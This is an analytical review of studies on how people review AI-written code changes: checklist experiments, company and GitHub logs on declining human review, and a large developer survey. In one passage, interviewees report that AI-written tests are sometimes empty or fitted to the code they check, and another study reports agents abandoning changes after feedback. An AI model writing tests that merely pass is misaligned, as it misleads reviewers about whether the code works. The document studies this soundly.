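A checklist could save reviewers from having to remember what to look for. A fourth team gave the three jEdit changes to 70 programmers at an outsourcing company in India and analysed the results of 67. Some had no aid, some had a checklist of 18 items, and some had a guided version of the same list. The guided version took reviewers through the code one class or method at a time, highlighting each one and showing only the relevant items. They had to mark each item as checked before continuing.

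Reviewers with the ordinary checklist found more defects per minute in the 233-line change with complex logic, but the checklist had no clear benefit in the other two changes. The guided checklist seemed to help in the small change, but not after the researchers accounted for factors such as stress and hours already worked that day. In the 490-line change, they found weak signs that the guided checklist made reviewers less effective. People using it also took about half an hour longer to complete the experiment.

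The researchers made sure that every defect had at least one relevant checklist item, an advantage that real checklists don't have. Even so, participants on average found only 12.5% of the defects in the small change, 7.5% in the 490-line change and 2.4% in the 233-line change, far below the rates that Baum and colleagues measured with the same code. Most participants rarely reviewed code, and 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day. They found so few defects that there was little room for differences between the groups. The gap in detection rates between these reviewers and the earlier ones was much larger than any effect of the checklists.

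The researchers expected checklists to help by reducing cognitive load, which they measured with a questionnaire after each review. The ordinary checklist did reduce cognitive load in the change with complex logic. In the small change, however, people who reported a higher load found more defects, perhaps because they were trying harder.

The researchers suspect that the guided version was too rigid for longer changes. This would fit with *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), which studied experienced reviewers at work and describes their strategies as opportunistic, adapted to what they come across in the code. The novices in the checklist experiment might need more guidance than such experts, though the guidance did not clearly help them.

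The guided checklist would also take a long time on a very large change. The three jEdit changes show 754 lines in total, so if the additional half hour grew in proportion, 13,000 lines would take almost nine hours longer than an unaided review. Repetitive code might need less time, but reviewers might also start marking items without checking them, as they could in the experiment. Of the aids in these four experiments, the guided checklist is the most similar to a viewed mark, because it recorded which parts a reviewer had checked and what for. Completing that record did not consistently help people find more defects.

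## How much human review AI-written changes get: one company and public GitHub

Companies and open-source projects don't know how many defects their everyday changes contain, but their review tools log comments, approvals and times. A log can show that nobody responded to a change, or that it was approved after two minutes, but not whether anyone read the code. Researchers have used logs from one company, several hundred firms and public GitHub projects to estimate how much human review AI-written changes receive.

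### A company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the results using the company's internal logs, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the researchers don't name, paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

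The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things also changed at the company, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

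Across the whole company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. He and colleagues conclude that the load per reviewer doubled. They appear to have divided the first figure by the second, which would count pull requests that no person reviewed. Without those, the load grew about 1.6-fold. The company relied more and more on AI review, which overtook human review within months of the announcement.

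| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a silent approval, without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares could fall without people reviewing less because the number of pull requests grew. For every 100 in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those dates, people commented on 39 of the 100 and later 65 of the 310, silently approved about 50 and later 146, and left 11 and later 99 without any human review. Reviewers therefore commented on more pull requests, roughly in line with their own growing numbers, but the total grew much faster. This fits the researchers' count for individuals, in which the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout,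 while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

Pull requests with no recorded human review are easier to interpret than approvals without comments, although a colleague may still have looked at some of those pull requests.

He and colleagues also found that, after the announcement, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after controlling for size. They were no less likely to receive a human review, which suggests that coverage dropped because of the growing volume and the company's new procedures, not because reviewers singled out AI-written code. The researchers see the extra comments as a sign of engagement. The extra time is harder to interpret because it includes periods when nobody is looking at the pull request, such as a weekend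 spent waiting for an answer.

The company's 90th-percentile review time for merged pull requests rose to about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests on which a person had commented, it rose to about 114 hours and fell only to about 73, compared with 63 before the rush. The company regained its speed by sending fewer changes through review with human comments and using AI review and automatic approval for some of them instead.

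### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. One might expect that share to grow if reviewers had begun to miss many more defects. The number of reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers consider essentially flat. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some harm to quality.

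The merge rate provides little information because reviewers and their automated substitutes decide what to merge. If they become more lenient, more defective changes get through and the merge rate rises.

Reverts happen after merging, so they are better evidence, but the revert rate rises only slightly when reviewers miss more defects. Programmers usually fix a defect with another change instead of reverting the original. Suppose that 1,000 changes contain 100 defects, and that one in ten of the defects reviewers miss leads to a revert. If reviewers catch 60 defects, the 40 they miss cause four reverts. If they catch only 30, the 70 they miss cause seven. Reviewers miss 75% more defects in the second case, but the revert rate is only 0.7% instead of 0.4%. Companies also revert changes for other reasons, such as a cancelled feature, and a few of those reverts could easily hide the difference.

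It also takes time for someone to notice a defect and revert the change. AI-written pull requests increased most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so many of the defects had only a few months to surface. Rapid growth also lowers the measured revert rate, even if quality stays the same. If a company reverts 2% of its changes a month after merging them, and merges 1,000 in one month and 1,300 in the next, it will record 20 reverts among 1,300 changes in the second month, or about 1.5%.

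In the study, AI-written pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts. A revert is itself a pull request that undoes an earlier change, so this result shows only that the company rarely labelled reverts as AI-written, not how often anyone reverted an AI-written change.

The researchers also found that authors were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) within a week of merging an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also about five points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they were probably just busier. The check is sensible, but it misses fixes by colleagues, and the researchers had no data on which files a fix touched. They call the result suggestive.

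### Firms on the Jellyfish platform

A single company may be unusual, and this one spent freely on AI. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, two economists at Harvard, studied 655 firms that use Jellyfish, a platform for monitoring their own software development. They compared each firm before and after it adopted coding agents, using differences in when firms adopted them. They revised their working paper in November 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the new results, which replace the lower figures in October's news reports.

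| Measure | Change after a firm adopted coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from opening a pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +38.6% |
| Completed tasks in the firm's planning software | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

Pull requests seem to have grown more in number than in size. If the two estimates in the first rows apply to the same code, the average pull request became only about 6% longer (1.44 ÷ 1.357 = 1.06). An earlier analysis by the platform's owner, Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?*, found that AI-assisted pull requests were 18% longer. Either increase would leave a typical pull request far shorter than the 13,000-line OCaml change, so these firms' reviewers mostly face more pull requests of familiar length.

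The revised delay of 56.1% is measured to approval, while the 49% in October's reports was measured to the merge, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the estimate changed. Both the wait for a reviewer and the review itself took nearly 60% longer. According to October reports such as UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the share of pull requests in which reviewers requested changes also nearly doubled. If this holds in the revised data, it would be better evidence of careful review than any delay, because a reviewer has to object to something specific. It could also mean that the submitted code was worse, and Chen and Stratton's model implies that quality fell.

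People still do most of the reviewing at these firms, although 79.1% of the firms have adopted AI review tools. The economists estimate that firms put 22.7% less labour into writing code and 43.4% more into reviewing it. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew that part of the code. Programmers in Bacchelli and Bird's study said that people who know the files give deeper feedback, so relying on these reviewers is probably the best use of limited attention. But it also means that a firm can't quickly add reviewers by hiring.

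Woodruff had claimed that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it unread. After reading the study, he withdrew that claim and now concludes that the typical firm reads the code more closely. The delays and comments fit his new view but don't establish it, because elapsed time includes waiting and some of the comments probably come from AI. In the October version, comments rose by 35% and AI wrote 23.3% of all comments. If both figures apply to the same pull requests, and AI had written no comments before, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.035).

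The firms' results can also be compatible with those of He and colleagues, who found that the share of pull requests with a human comment fell by almost half. An average can rise while reviewers comment on fewer changes. For example, ten pull requests with one comment each have the same total as ten where two have five comments each and the rest have none. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how the comments are distributed.

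The unchanged number of bug reports deserves more weight than a flat revert rate, because customers and colleagues can report a defect even if no one reverts the change that caused it. But the paper has no data on outages, and Woodruff points out that firms that pay to monitor their development may be more disciplined than most. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its current pace and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding has. Managers who see these figures will want faster approvals, but they can't tell from a log whether an approval was faster because the tool was better or because the reviewer read less.

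### Agent-written pull requests on public GitHub

Anyone can inspect public GitHub projects, so researchers have studied them much more often. Most of these studies use AIDev, a collection of agent-written pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. According to *VeeReview* (2026), AIDev includes 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers usually work with about 33,600 of them, from 2,807 of the more popular repositories.

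AIDev doesn't cleanly separate agents' work from people's. Agents leave traces that researchers can search for, such as a branch name beginning with "codex/". But *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that some agents open pull requests under the account of the person using them. This is common. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), more than half of the comments on agent-written pull requests were on ones that a developer had opened under their own account. That developer may have read every line beforehand, and GitHub would have no record of it.

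Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted who reviewed the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in the popular repositories. They also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in repositories that had both. Their reviewer figures are shares of reviewed pull requests, which the table converts into shares of all pull requests.

| Who reviewed | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
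|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

There are three reasons to be careful with the simple interpretation of the 61.4%, that nobody looked at most of the code that agents wrote.

The researchers counted every pull request without comments as not reviewed, even if someone had approved it, because they could not tell whether the approver had read the change carefully. By this rule, 61% of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied would count as having no human review before the AI rush, although people had approved most of those. The company's share rose to 79% by April 2026. For agent-written pull requests on GitHub, the share is 84%, counting only reviews by people.

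The share of agent-written pull requests that got no review also varied by repository. It was 28.9% in repositories that had both human-written and agent-written pull requests, and 74% in the others. Many of those others may be small projects where one person writes and merges everything, so nobody else is there to review changes.

Finally, one agent wrote most of the pull requests in the dataset. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a nearly identical set of 33,707 pull requests, of which Codex wrote 21,799. Of the whole set, 28.3% were merged within a minute of being opened, and Codex wrote about 98% of those. Nobody can review a typical change of 68 lines in under a minute, so either someone read it elsewhere before opening the pull request or nobody read it before merging, and the log is the same in both cases. These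 merges could account for almost half of the pull requests without a review.

The instant merges also help explain why other studies of AIDev find that agent-written changes move quickly. Li and colleagues found that Codex's pull requests closed about ten times faster than human ones, but couldn't tell whether anyone had scrutinised them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that all five agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the agents received more comments. At the company, AI-written changes took longer, but the researchers compared changes by the same author and of similar size.

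Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at a more recent sample of 230 agent-written pull requests, merged in May and early June 2026, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. The share with a human reviewer was 87.5% for Cursor and 33.3% for Claude Code. Each agent had few pull requests, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but any overall figure for AI-written code clearly depends on which agents are in the sample.

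### Who reviewed agents and who reviewed people

The comparison within shared repositories is more informative because both kinds of pull request come from the same projects. People helped review similar shares of both, 30.1% of the agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. But when people reviewed agent-written changes, an AI reviewer usually took part too. People alone reviewed 5.7% of the agent-written pull requests, compared with 16.5% of the human-written ones.

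Duma and colleagues sorted human comments using text rules and found that 25.9% of those on agent-written changes were commands to an AI, such as an instruction to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. Excluding commands and routine messages to automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one.

These figures are a rough guide to how much discussion each kind of change receives, and a poorer guide to its depth. The remaining comments include "looks good to me" and "thanks" as well as detailed criticism, which the researchers' annotators couldn't reliably tell apart. A command can also result from careful reading. A reviewer who tells an agent to return 0 for unknown discount codes has understood the code better than one who thanks a colleague. The researchers also didn't account for the size or difficulty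 of the changes.

### Duplicated code and friendly comments

A diff usually doesn't show that a new function does the same thing as an existing one. Duplicates cause trouble later, when a programmer fixes a bug in one copy and misses the other.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured how often agents do this. A language model converted each new function in a pull request into a list of numbers, which is similar for functions with similar purposes. The researchers compared these lists with those of all existing functions and scored the pull request by the highest similarity they found, roughly on a scale from 0 for unrelated code to 1 for practically identical code. The average score for agents was 0.29, which was 1.87 times the average of 0.15 for people.

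This does not mean that agents wrote 1.87 times as many duplicates, because the score depends on a pull request's single closest match, and one that adds ten functions has ten chances of a high score. If the researchers counted pull requests that add no functions as zero, agents would also score higher just by adding functions more often. The comparison is based on 617 pull requests from a single Python project, crewAI, because the calculation required a lot of computing. The title's "More Code" has little support in the wider sample of 3,858 pull requests, where agents added 23.8 lines on average and people added 23.0.

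*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) provides some independent evidence for the main claim. It tested agents on a series of tasks in real repositories. The agents almost always looked at the relevant code they had written earlier, but the share of it that they reused fell from 83.9% to 69.1% as the tasks went on. An agent can therefore read existing code and still write it again. If reviewers noticed this, they might refer to existing code more often when the author is an agent, especially in large repositories. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* found only weak support for this prediction, and the result changed with the details of the analysis.

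Huang and colleagues also examined the tone of reviewers' comments and concluded that reviewers express more neutral or positive emotions towards AI-written changes. They suggested that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. They didn't measure approvals or ask reviewers how they felt, so their findings don't show that reviewers feel better about approving AI-written code.

The researchers ran a program that sorts English text by emotion on reviewers' comments. Comments on agent-written changes scored higher for neutral tone, joy and sadness, while comments on human-written changes scored higher for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Reviewers' commands to the AI could explain part of the difference. A quarter of human comments on agent-written changes in Duma and colleagues' data are commands, and "fix the failing test" sounds neutral whatever the reviewer thinks of the code.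 People may also be less inclined to argue with a machine. The program was trained on general English, and the researchers warn that it may misjudge technical discussions.

The researchers also didn't directly test the suggestion that reviewers overlook duplicates. The emotion scores come from all the Python projects in the sample, but the duplication scores come from only one of them. The researchers didn't check whether reviewers of the most repetitive changes had noticed the repetition. In surveys, developers describe how they review AI-written code and report attitudes that logs can't record.

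### Predicting which changes will take the most effort

If reviewers can't read everything, a project could try to choose in advance what they focus on. Dao and colleagues trained a model to predict which agent-written pull requests would take the most effort, using only what is known when a pull request opens. The model's 35 inputs include the number of lines added and removed, the types of files, the length of the description, and whether it contains a plan.

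The model ranks pull requests by expected effort. Given a random high-effort pull request and a random other one, it ranks the high-effort one first 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of this comes from size, since ranking by the number of changed lines alone is right 93% of the time. On repositories not in its training data, the model was right 83% of the time and size alone 65%. A project that reviewed only the top 20% of the model's ranking would cover 69% of the high-effort pull requests.

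The researchers measured effort by adding up the reviews and comments on each pull request, including those from automated accounts, and classed the top fifth as high-effort. Leaving out the automated messages changed hardly any of the classifications. A pull request that a colleague studied for three hours and then approved with a single click would count as low-effort, and so would one that nobody opened. The model can therefore help maintainers plan their day by predicting where discussion will happen, but it can't predict how much reading a change needs, because its training data doesn't include reading.

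Dao and colleagues also describe agents abandoning a change after human feedback as a frequent failure, but only 3.8% of the 2,364 cases they examined met their strict definition of it. That definition leaves out pull requests that nobody closed, so the true share may be higher.

They recommend giving extra scrutiny to pull requests with more than 500 added lines, rejecting complex ones that come without a plan, and quickly accepting simple fixes. Extra scrutiny for large pull requests is reasonable, given that reviewers in the jEdit experiment found a smaller share of the defects in large changes. Quickly accepting simple fixes is riskier, because a ranking based mainly on size would put the discount-code change near the bottom, and a project would merge it along with the simple fixes.

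## What 2,590 developers said about reviewing AI-assisted changes

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports how developers at one large software company experience reviewing AI-assisted changes. The researchers don't name the company but call it their own, and three of the four work at Microsoft, where Newman was an intern during the study. AI is part of daily work at the company, and 82% of the respondents had used it to review code.

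### Who answered and what they compared

The researchers first interviewed 24 developers for 50 minutes each. They recruited 17 by contacting the people who had commented on the most pull requests in two very large repositories. They chose most of the others because their recent comments suggested they reviewed with AI. The interviewees therefore had heavier review loads than most developers.

The researchers based the survey questions on themes from the interviews. They drew a random sample of 50,000 people who had posted a comment on the company's development platform in the previous six weeks, and emailed 28,130 of them in waves. Between July 29 and August 21, 2026, 2,590 people gave usable answers, a response rate of 9%, and 1,806 finished the survey. Developers who are fed up with reviewing may have been more willing to answer, or may have been too busy to answer. The sample also leaves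 out anyone who approves changes without ever writing a comment, so it probably misses some of the least careful reviewers.

Far fewer than 2,590 people answered the questions about what AI had changed. Most of these questions got between 242 and 322 answers, because the researchers asked them only of developers who had worked before their colleagues began writing code with AI, and showed each developer a random part of the list. With 316 answers, chance could shift a result of 60% by about five percentage points either way.

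Nobody surveyed these developers before AI arrived, so their answers about that time rely on memory. The researchers tested whether the answers to each question leaned clearly to one side of neutral, and the last column of the table gives the results.

| What the reviewer experienced | At least half the time now | More often than before AI | Less often | Clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change that was too large or touched too many files | 47% | 60% | 13% | more |
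| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% | more |
| A review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% | more |
| Extra time spent working out a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% | more |
| Code that looked right but was wrong in a way that was hard to notice | 27% | 40% | 26% | more |
| An author who could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% | more |
| Too little information about the author's intent | 25% | 31% | 33% | none |
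| No evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% | none |
| A description without the context the reviewer needed | 33% | 20% | 47% | less |
| Corrections that did not address the reviewer's comments | 14% | 24% | 31% | less |

Respondents agreed most about the size of changes. The typical pull request in logs from other companies is still short, so complaints about size may be due to a few very long changes, or to reviewers having less time for each one. Of the 825 people who compared how hard it was to keep up with reviews, 56% said it had become harder and 22% said it had become easier.

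Reviewers have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness, so the answers of the 47% who said they fell short of their own standard more often deserve some weight. But those answers don't show how many more defects the reviewers missed, if any. People are also poor judges of what affects their reviews. Most participants in the file-order experiment denied that a file's position had mattered, though it had.

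The researchers measured fatigue differently, by asking people to agree or disagree with statements. 56% agreed that review drained them more than before and 24% disagreed, while 53% agreed that they had less patience and focus for it and 19% disagreed. People tend to agree with statements they are shown, so the agreement figures are probably somewhat too high, but that alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 32 and 34 points.

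### What makes these changes harder to review

Several interviewees described authors who had not read their own code. One said that when he asks authors why they did something, they reply that the AI did it and they left it that way. Another had tried to coach an agent through the person using it, but the agent eventually failed.

The survey supports part of this. Respondents who said authors were more often unable to explain a change outnumbered those who said the opposite by almost two to one, but the result was only moderately significant (p = 0.03). The test gives more weight to strong answers, so respondents who had seen an improvement presumably tended to report a large one. Respondents also said authors ignored their comments less often. Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees had worse experiences because they review so much, and because one of their repositories contains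 a lot of old code that AI handles badly.

The evidence on missing intent is also mixed. One interviewee often finds code for situations that may never arise, asks whether the author meant to include it, and hears that they didn't. In the survey, 56% said they now spend more effort checking whether a change solves the right problem, and 15% disagreed. Yet respondents were no more likely than before to lack information about the author's intent, and descriptions had improved. Interviewees thought AI had led more authors to include a description, though it often omits the reason for the change.

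For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) reached reviewers outside this company, many of them through open-source projects. Of their 239 respondents, 65% said that a vague or generic AI-written description makes them more likely to postpone or skip a review. An agent can describe at length what the code does without mentioning why anyone wanted it. In the discount example, a description could accurately say that the function returns `None` for invalid codes, but the reviewer would still have to ask whether the author meant to change the result for unknown codes.

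Some of the faulty changes pass every test. One interviewee described a fix that solved the problem it targeted but broke the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. Interviewees also said that AI-written tests can be empty or fitted to the code they check. Newman and colleagues count missing tests among the problems that AI has eased, but their respondents were evenly split, with 34% on each side.

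Finally, reviewers have lost some of the cues that told them how closely to read. They used to read faster when a colleague had a record of writing working code. One interviewee said she now has to examine every pull request as if an intern had written it, because she can't tell how much her colleague contributed. Asking authors to disclose their use of AI might restore this cue, but the interviewees disagreed about whether disclosure is useful.

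### Spinellis's explanation

*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) argues that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than when they work without it. Someone who changes unfamiliar code unaided can't make progress until they understand it. Someone who uses an agent can accept its change once it passes the automated tests, without understanding the code, and can wrongly believe that they understand the change.

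They therefore have to judge their own understanding, which people do badly. Spinellis cites the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves because they lack the skill to notice their mistakes. He concludes that junior programmers are more at risk. He also cites the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original study, students thought they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers far better than they did. He suggests that the same could apply to code.

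The code itself makes this worse because a language model produces likely continuations of a text, so even its faulty code looks plausible. With human-written code, a reviewer can often catch a mistake by thinking differently from the author. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, accepting wrong suggestions and overlooking problems the system failed to address.

Authors who use an agent no longer have to understand code to make it work. This explains the survey's results for authors better than its results for reviewers, who never had to make a colleague's code work and so could always approve code they had misunderstood. But reviewers could usually assume that the author understood the code. If the author merely passes on an agent's work, perhaps nobody understands it.

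The survey answers fit the idea of overconfidence less well, since many reviewers admit that their reviews are too shallow. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, a VentureBeat article, reports similar doubts in a separate survey of 377 engineers and managers. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 58% said that they understood the intent but not every detail. CodeRabbit, which sponsored that survey, sells AI review and benefits if readers conclude that people can't review these changes without it. Reviewers can also know that they often skim and still misjudge how well they understand a particular change. A questionnaire can't detect this, because respondents would have to report misunderstandings they don't know they have. Researchers could instead ask reviewers to rate their understanding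 of a change and then test them on it.

Forty percent of the developers said they now see subtly wrong code more often, which modestly supports the concern about plausible-looking faults. The true increase may be larger, because reviewers can only report faults that someone eventually noticed. But some of the increase may come from reviewers reading more changes.

Reviewers' answers about trust go against Spinellis. Rahman and colleagues asked how willing people were to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its tests. For a change meant to tidy code without altering its behaviour, 52% were likely to accept it from a person and 20% from an AI. The gap was no smaller among less experienced reviewers. The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the researchers consider the gap an upper limit. In practice, people who say they distrust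 AI may still approve its clean-looking code.

### From lines to design and intent

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees said this was partly because AI review removes many small mistakes before a person looks, which leaves more time for design, and partly because people have too much code to read line by line.

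Later design discussions may also explain part of the shift. In the paper's table, 44% agreed that authors discuss design with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed. (The text gives 56% and 15%, which are the figures for another question.) Agents make it easy to build something and test it, so reviewers may not see the design until the code is finished. One engineering manager asks his team to submit a plan with each change, explaining the design and the reasons for it.

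The discount example shows the risk of reading only for intent. Rejecting expired codes is sensible, and returning `None` for invalid ones is defensible. A reviewer who checked only the aim and the design would approve the change, and the checkout page would crash.

Review comments don't clearly show this shift. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code were aimed at understanding it, compared with 17% of their comments on agent-written code. One would expect the opposite if reviewers were asking more about intent. They may ask less because nobody can answer, or they may think about the design without writing down their questions.

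*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) argues that line-by-line review doesn't suit AI-generated code at scale. It proposes tools that work out the developer's intent from sources such as conversations with the agent, measure how far the code departs from that intent, and highlight the parts that most need a person's attention.

### A causal model built from 3,100 opinions

Agarwal and colleagues turned their collection of blog articles and forum threads into a causal model. A language model attached short labels, each with a supporting quotation, to passages from a sample of 3,100 documents. The researchers then built the causal model largely by hand. It has 26 factors and 67 links between them. Each link is a claim that more of one factor increases or decreases another, and the direction of three links is disputed.

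The main path starts with the volume of code, which increases the load on reviewers. A higher load makes reviews shallower, both directly and by tiring reviewers, and shallower reviews catch fewer problems. Polished code also makes reviewers less vigilant, though scepticism counteracts this. Shallow reviews reduce reviewers' skill and their understanding of the code, which makes their next reviews worse.

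The company's developers also reported heavier review loads, shallower reviews and fatigue. But Newman and colleagues report these answers as separate percentages, so the percentages don't show whether the most heavily loaded reviewers are also the least thorough. The two studies are also less independent than they look, since developers who answer surveys may have read the same blogs.

The model and the survey differ on two points. The model treats lost intent as a basic property of agent-written code, but the survey found no clear change in how often reviewers lack the intent behind the code. The model also implies that reviewers who concentrate on design gradually lose their grasp of the code, even if they review carefully. The survey found no clear tendency here, as 43% agreed that review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the codebase and 38% disagreed.

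Agarwal and colleagues describe the model as proposed, not validated, and acknowledge that their sources over-represent early adopters and vendors. Their data from public GitHub projects also partly conflict with the idea that reviewers are giving up. The share of merged agent-written pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the usual 14% for human-written ones by early 2026, though the reviews may have been shallow.

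### Which strategies reviewers found helpful

Newman and colleagues asked about 36 strategies in three lists. For the 14 strategies on organisation and workflow, they report how many people had used each one or seen it used, and how many put it among their two most helpful. The table shows eight of these.

| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
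| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before anyone requests a review | 41% | 15% |
| Block changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Train reviewers or hold sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Hold meetings or send messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

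This ranking favours common strategies, because people are unlikely to choose one they have never seen. Size limits rank low, but about three in five of the people who had seen them put them in their top two (11 ÷ 18). About five in six of those who had seen training did the same. These ratios are rough, since someone who had seen just two strategies had little choice about which to pick.

For the other two lists, the researchers used a Plackett–Luce model, which corrects for this problem. It gives each strategy a number called its worth, and the worths in a list add up to 1. The probability that someone ranks a strategy first is its worth divided by the total worth of the strategies available to them. The researchers estimated the worths that best match everyone's choices.

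In the list on AI review, having authors run an AI review before they ask a person had the highest worth (0.29), followed by using several passes or agents (0.20). Someone comparing only these two would therefore rank the authors' check first 59% of the time (0.29 ÷ 0.49).

None of the eight strategies for managing reviewers' own attention was clearly more helpful than the others. Being selective within a pull request and setting aside more time scored highest, at 0.16 each, and doing related reviews together scored lowest, at 0.09. If all eight were equally helpful, each would score 0.125, which is within every strategy's margin of error. Selective reading was the most widely used, by 57%, and it predates coding agents. In *Code Review Comprehension*, reviewers read changes of up to six files and 176 lines from top to bottom, but took larger ones in chunks or in order of difficulty.

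Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through rounds of AI review before anyone else looks at a change. This would move work back to authors and might force them to understand their code. But an author can pass the AI's objections straight back to the agent without reading the objections or the code. The survey also doesn't show that AI review reduces the load on reviewers. Respondents who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because overloaded people are quicker to adopt it.

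They also recommend that organisations count reviewing in performance evaluations and avoid targets such as the number of pull requests, which AI makes easy to inflate. They say tools should direct reviewers to the riskiest changes and show the author's intent, but warn that steering attention may make reviewers worse at finding defects on their own. These recommendations are based on what people found helpful, and nobody measured whether any of the strategies led reviewers to find more defects.

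### Whether anyone asked for a record of what they had read

None of the 36 strategies or 11 specific uses of AI in the survey involves recording which files or lines a reviewer has read. The closest AI use is checking whether authors have dealt with earlier comments, which 34% use AI to do. The researchers suggest coloured maps of a change, but these would show whether a person or an AI wrote each part, not whether anyone has read it.

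This is weak evidence that reviewers don't want such records. The interviewers asked how tools could better support review, and none of the wishes they report concerns tracking. But the survey's options came from the interviews, so respondents could raise tracking only under "other", which 13% chose in the list on attention. Reviewers whose tools already have viewed marks might also have no reason to ask for them.

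*Does Order Matter?*, a research paper, recommends indicators that show how much attention each file has received. It draws on an earlier survey of 1,355 developers, in which 64% worried that the default file order might make them miss bugs. Those developers asked for a better order that kept related files together, not for a record of their reading.

If reviewers read selectively, a useful tracking tool would also have to record which files they chose to skip. Otherwise, a reviewer who means to read only the riskiest 20 of 60 files would never fill the progress bar, and an unmarked file could be one they skipped on purpose or one they forgot.

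## Very large machine-written changes at OCaml, Node.js and Bun

Extremely long changes are rare in the logs, so the best evidence about them comes from individual cases. Three open-source projects dealt with very large machine-written changes between November 2025 and May 2026. The smallest of these changes was about 27 times as long as the longest change in the planted-defect experiments, and the largest was about 2,000 times as long.

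| Project | Size | Who offered it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCaml, November 2025 | about 13,000 lines | a user from outside the project | the maintainers declined it |
| Node.js, early 2026 | about 19,000 lines | a member of the project's steering committee | still a proposal in May 2026 |
| Bun, May 2026 | 1,009,272 lines added | the project's creator | he merged it after 11 days |

### OCaml: three separate costs

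The OCaml compiler turns OCaml source code into programs a computer can run. A debugger, which lets a programmer pause a running program and inspect it, needs information that links the machine's instructions to lines of source code, and DWARF is a common format for this information. According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, OCaml has limited support for debugging native programs, and the developer Joel Reymont needed DWARF information for it.

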